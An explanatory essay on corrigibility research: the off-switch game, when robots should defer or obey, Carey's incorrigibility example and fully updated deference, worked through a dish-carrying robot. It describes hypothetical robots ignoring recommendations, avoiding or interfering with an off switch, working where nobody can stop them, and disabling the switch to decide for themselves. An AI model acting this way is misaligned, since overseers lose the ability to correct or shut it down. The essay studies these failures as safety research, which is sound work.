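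Δ = E[U × P(person allows the action)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, and the delay does no harm, the robot never loses by waiting. It gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the general result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

Overconfidence becomes a problem when waiting for a check lowers the robot's reward. Suppose carrying a dish at the right height earns +1, carrying it at the wrong height earns −3, and each check subtracts 0.01. A check always stops wrong actions and never stops right ones. It prevents a loss of 3 whenever the robot would have been wrong, so its value before the 0.01 is subtracted is 3 × P(wrong). At 99.86% confidence, the robot values the check at 0.004 and skips it. But if the user errs 30% of the time, the three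 picks warrant only 92.7% confidence, and the check is worth 0.22. The robot expects to gain 0.006 per dish by skipping the check, but it loses about 0.21 on average. It should check whenever its warranted confidence is below 99.67%.

The robot also has less reason to wait if it expects the person to make mistakes. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

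Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much the person's probability of allowing an action increases as the action's reward rises. A correction means the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot grows more certain, σ² shrinks and the benefit of waiting disappears, but the harm from being overruled by mistake remains. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

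In the dish example, if the user judges the robot's proposals wrongly 10% of the time, a robot that is 99.86% sure expects to lose about 0.10 per dish by waiting, even before counting the burden of the check. A robot that is 92.7% sure expects to gain about 0.10. But if the user is wrong 30% of the time when checking, as when answering questions, even the less certain robot loses about 0.12 by waiting. The argument for deferring therefore depends on the assumption that the user is more reliable when watching the robot at work than when answering its questions. This is plausible, since the user sees the dish pass over their own table.

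*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation. Uncertainty beyond that level made the robot more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

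### When obedience costs value, and when it protects

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives an order at every step and learns from it. If the person sometimes gives a poor order and the robot's model is correct, the robot can do better by acting on everything it has learned than by always obeying. This advantage eventually grows with the number of poor orders, since there are more mistakes to avoid.

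The result reverses if the model is wrong. Suppose the user wants dishes carried high over glasses, and orders a high motion when the dish robot's odds are 81 to 1 for "low". The robot, which has no feature for glasses, treats the order as one more answer. This lowers the odds to 9 to 1, so the robot still carries the dish low. An obedient robot would have done better by carrying it high.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. This suggests erring toward too many features rather than too few.

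They also propose a trial period in which the robot always obeys while it checks its model. For each order, it looks for weights that would make that order the best choice. A robot with the right features should nearly always find some, so if it often fails, its features are probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders helped robots with missing features and did not hinder the others. But the check would not detect the missing feature for glasses, since any single order fits some weight on height.

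They advise aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience while models of people remain unreliable.

### When the error removes the reason to defer

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty about the person's preferences does not protect against errors in how the robot represents them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code turns the −50 into +54.

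A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it rates both possible outcomes above the alternative, which is worth 1. It is uncertain which outcome will occur, but finding out wouldn't change its choice. One case in 20 ends in a loss of 50, which outweighs everything the person could gain in the others. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot would still rate the risky action above stopping.

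Carey then makes the robot shut down whenever the person tells it to, whatever it believes. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores the order. The person then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the protection fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the off switch works. For instance, a dish robot might score highest by working when the user is out of the room.

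Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a correct robot shuts down instead of working. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have earned, a faulty robot leaves the off switch alone when interfering with it would slightly reduce its total reward, but interferes when doing so would slightly increase it.

The example is artificial and a sign error is an extreme fault, but Carey's main point also applies to milder faults, because the theorems about deference assume the robot's belief is correct, and people need an off switch mainly when that belief is wrong. He recommends that shutdown depend on something easier to verify, such as one small module, instead of on the whole belief and reward function.

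### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, raises a related objection called the problem of fully updated deference, after an entry on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites. A robot that defers only because it expects to learn something will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. It may still be uncertain, but if it would learn nothing new from the person's objection, that uncertainty gives it no reason to defer.

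Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

One reply is that a robot which has correctly learned everything relevant should be free to ignore mistaken orders, as Milli and colleagues' results imply. This answers the objection only if the robot's model is correct. Those who favour keeping the robot uncertain can respond that it should also doubt its model. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, takes this view of Carey's result, attributing it to designers who had not specified the robot's uncertainty appropriately.

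Whether such doubt lasts depends on its form. Suppose the dish robot initially assigns a 5% probability to the user answering at random. Three low picks in a row reduce this to 1.8%, because random answers rarely agree. Checking is then worth 0.03, still more than the 0.01 penalty for doing it. After five low picks, the robot's doubt is so small that checking is worth only 0.008, so the robot skips it, even if all five picks were mistakes.

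Now suppose the robot suspects, with 5% probability, that the user misunderstands the question and answers wrongly 90% of the time. The robot cannot tell such a user from a careful one with the opposite preference by height answers alone, so its probability of being wrong stays at about 5%, and the check stays worth about 0.15, however many low picks it sees.

A robot can therefore remain uncertain after any number of answers, provided its designers included the right doubt. Carey objects that the designers would have to anticipate everything that could matter, and that a system protected against some kinds of error remains hard to correct when it has others. He also points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions is computationally intractable, so any real robot will rely on approximations that may contain errors of their own.

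*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what a robot can infer about a person's goal from an action, even when the person makes no mistakes. If every action that is best for the true goal is also among the best for another goal, the robot can't become certain of the true goal from that action, however reliable it assumes the person to be.

Suppose the dish robot is convinced, at odds of 729 to 1, that the user doesn't care about height, but the user wants the dishes low and guides the arm low. A user who didn't care would do the same half the time, so each correction only halves the odds, and it takes ten to overturn the false belief. The paper proposes that the person choose especially informative actions and that the robot interpret them accordingly. Under a fixed rule, the robot would follow the first correction at once.

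### A fixed duty to accept correction

The argument for a fixed duty depends on how much value each kind of failure loses. The table gives the average value per dish under the earlier payoffs, with each check subtracting 0.01 and a stopped action worth 0.

| Robot's warranted confidence | Acts without checking | Always checks, user never errs | Always checks, user errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
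| 99.86% | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.888 |
| 92.7% | 0.708 | 0.917 | 0.802 |

If the robot's 99.86% confidence is justified, always checking loses 0.006 per dish with a perfect user and 0.11 with one who errs 10% of the time. If only 92.7% confidence is justified, always checking gains 0.21 per dish with the perfect user and 0.09 with the imperfect one. With the imperfect user, the loss and gain are similar in size, so the better policy depends on how often robots are overconfident. A robot cannot determine that from its stated confidence, which is 99.86% in both cases.

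Requiring a robot to stop when told has much smaller downsides than requiring it to check every action or obey every order. It interrupts the robot only when the user objects, and stopping a dish robot only leaves some plates on the table. But stopping a moving car can be dangerous, and the person giving the order might be a toddler. Designers therefore have to decide in advance who can order the robot to stop and how it can do so safely.

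The dish robot's duty to stop can also be separate from what it learns. If the user says "stop" or pushes the arm down, the robot should comply immediately, even at odds of 729 to 1. It can then treat the intervention as fallible evidence, ask what was wrong, and keep its belief about height if the user says they only wanted to reach for a glass. A mistaken intervention would then delay the robot briefly without teaching it something false. Carey's routing problem remains, so the designers also have to make sure that the robot gains nothing by working where nobody can stop it.
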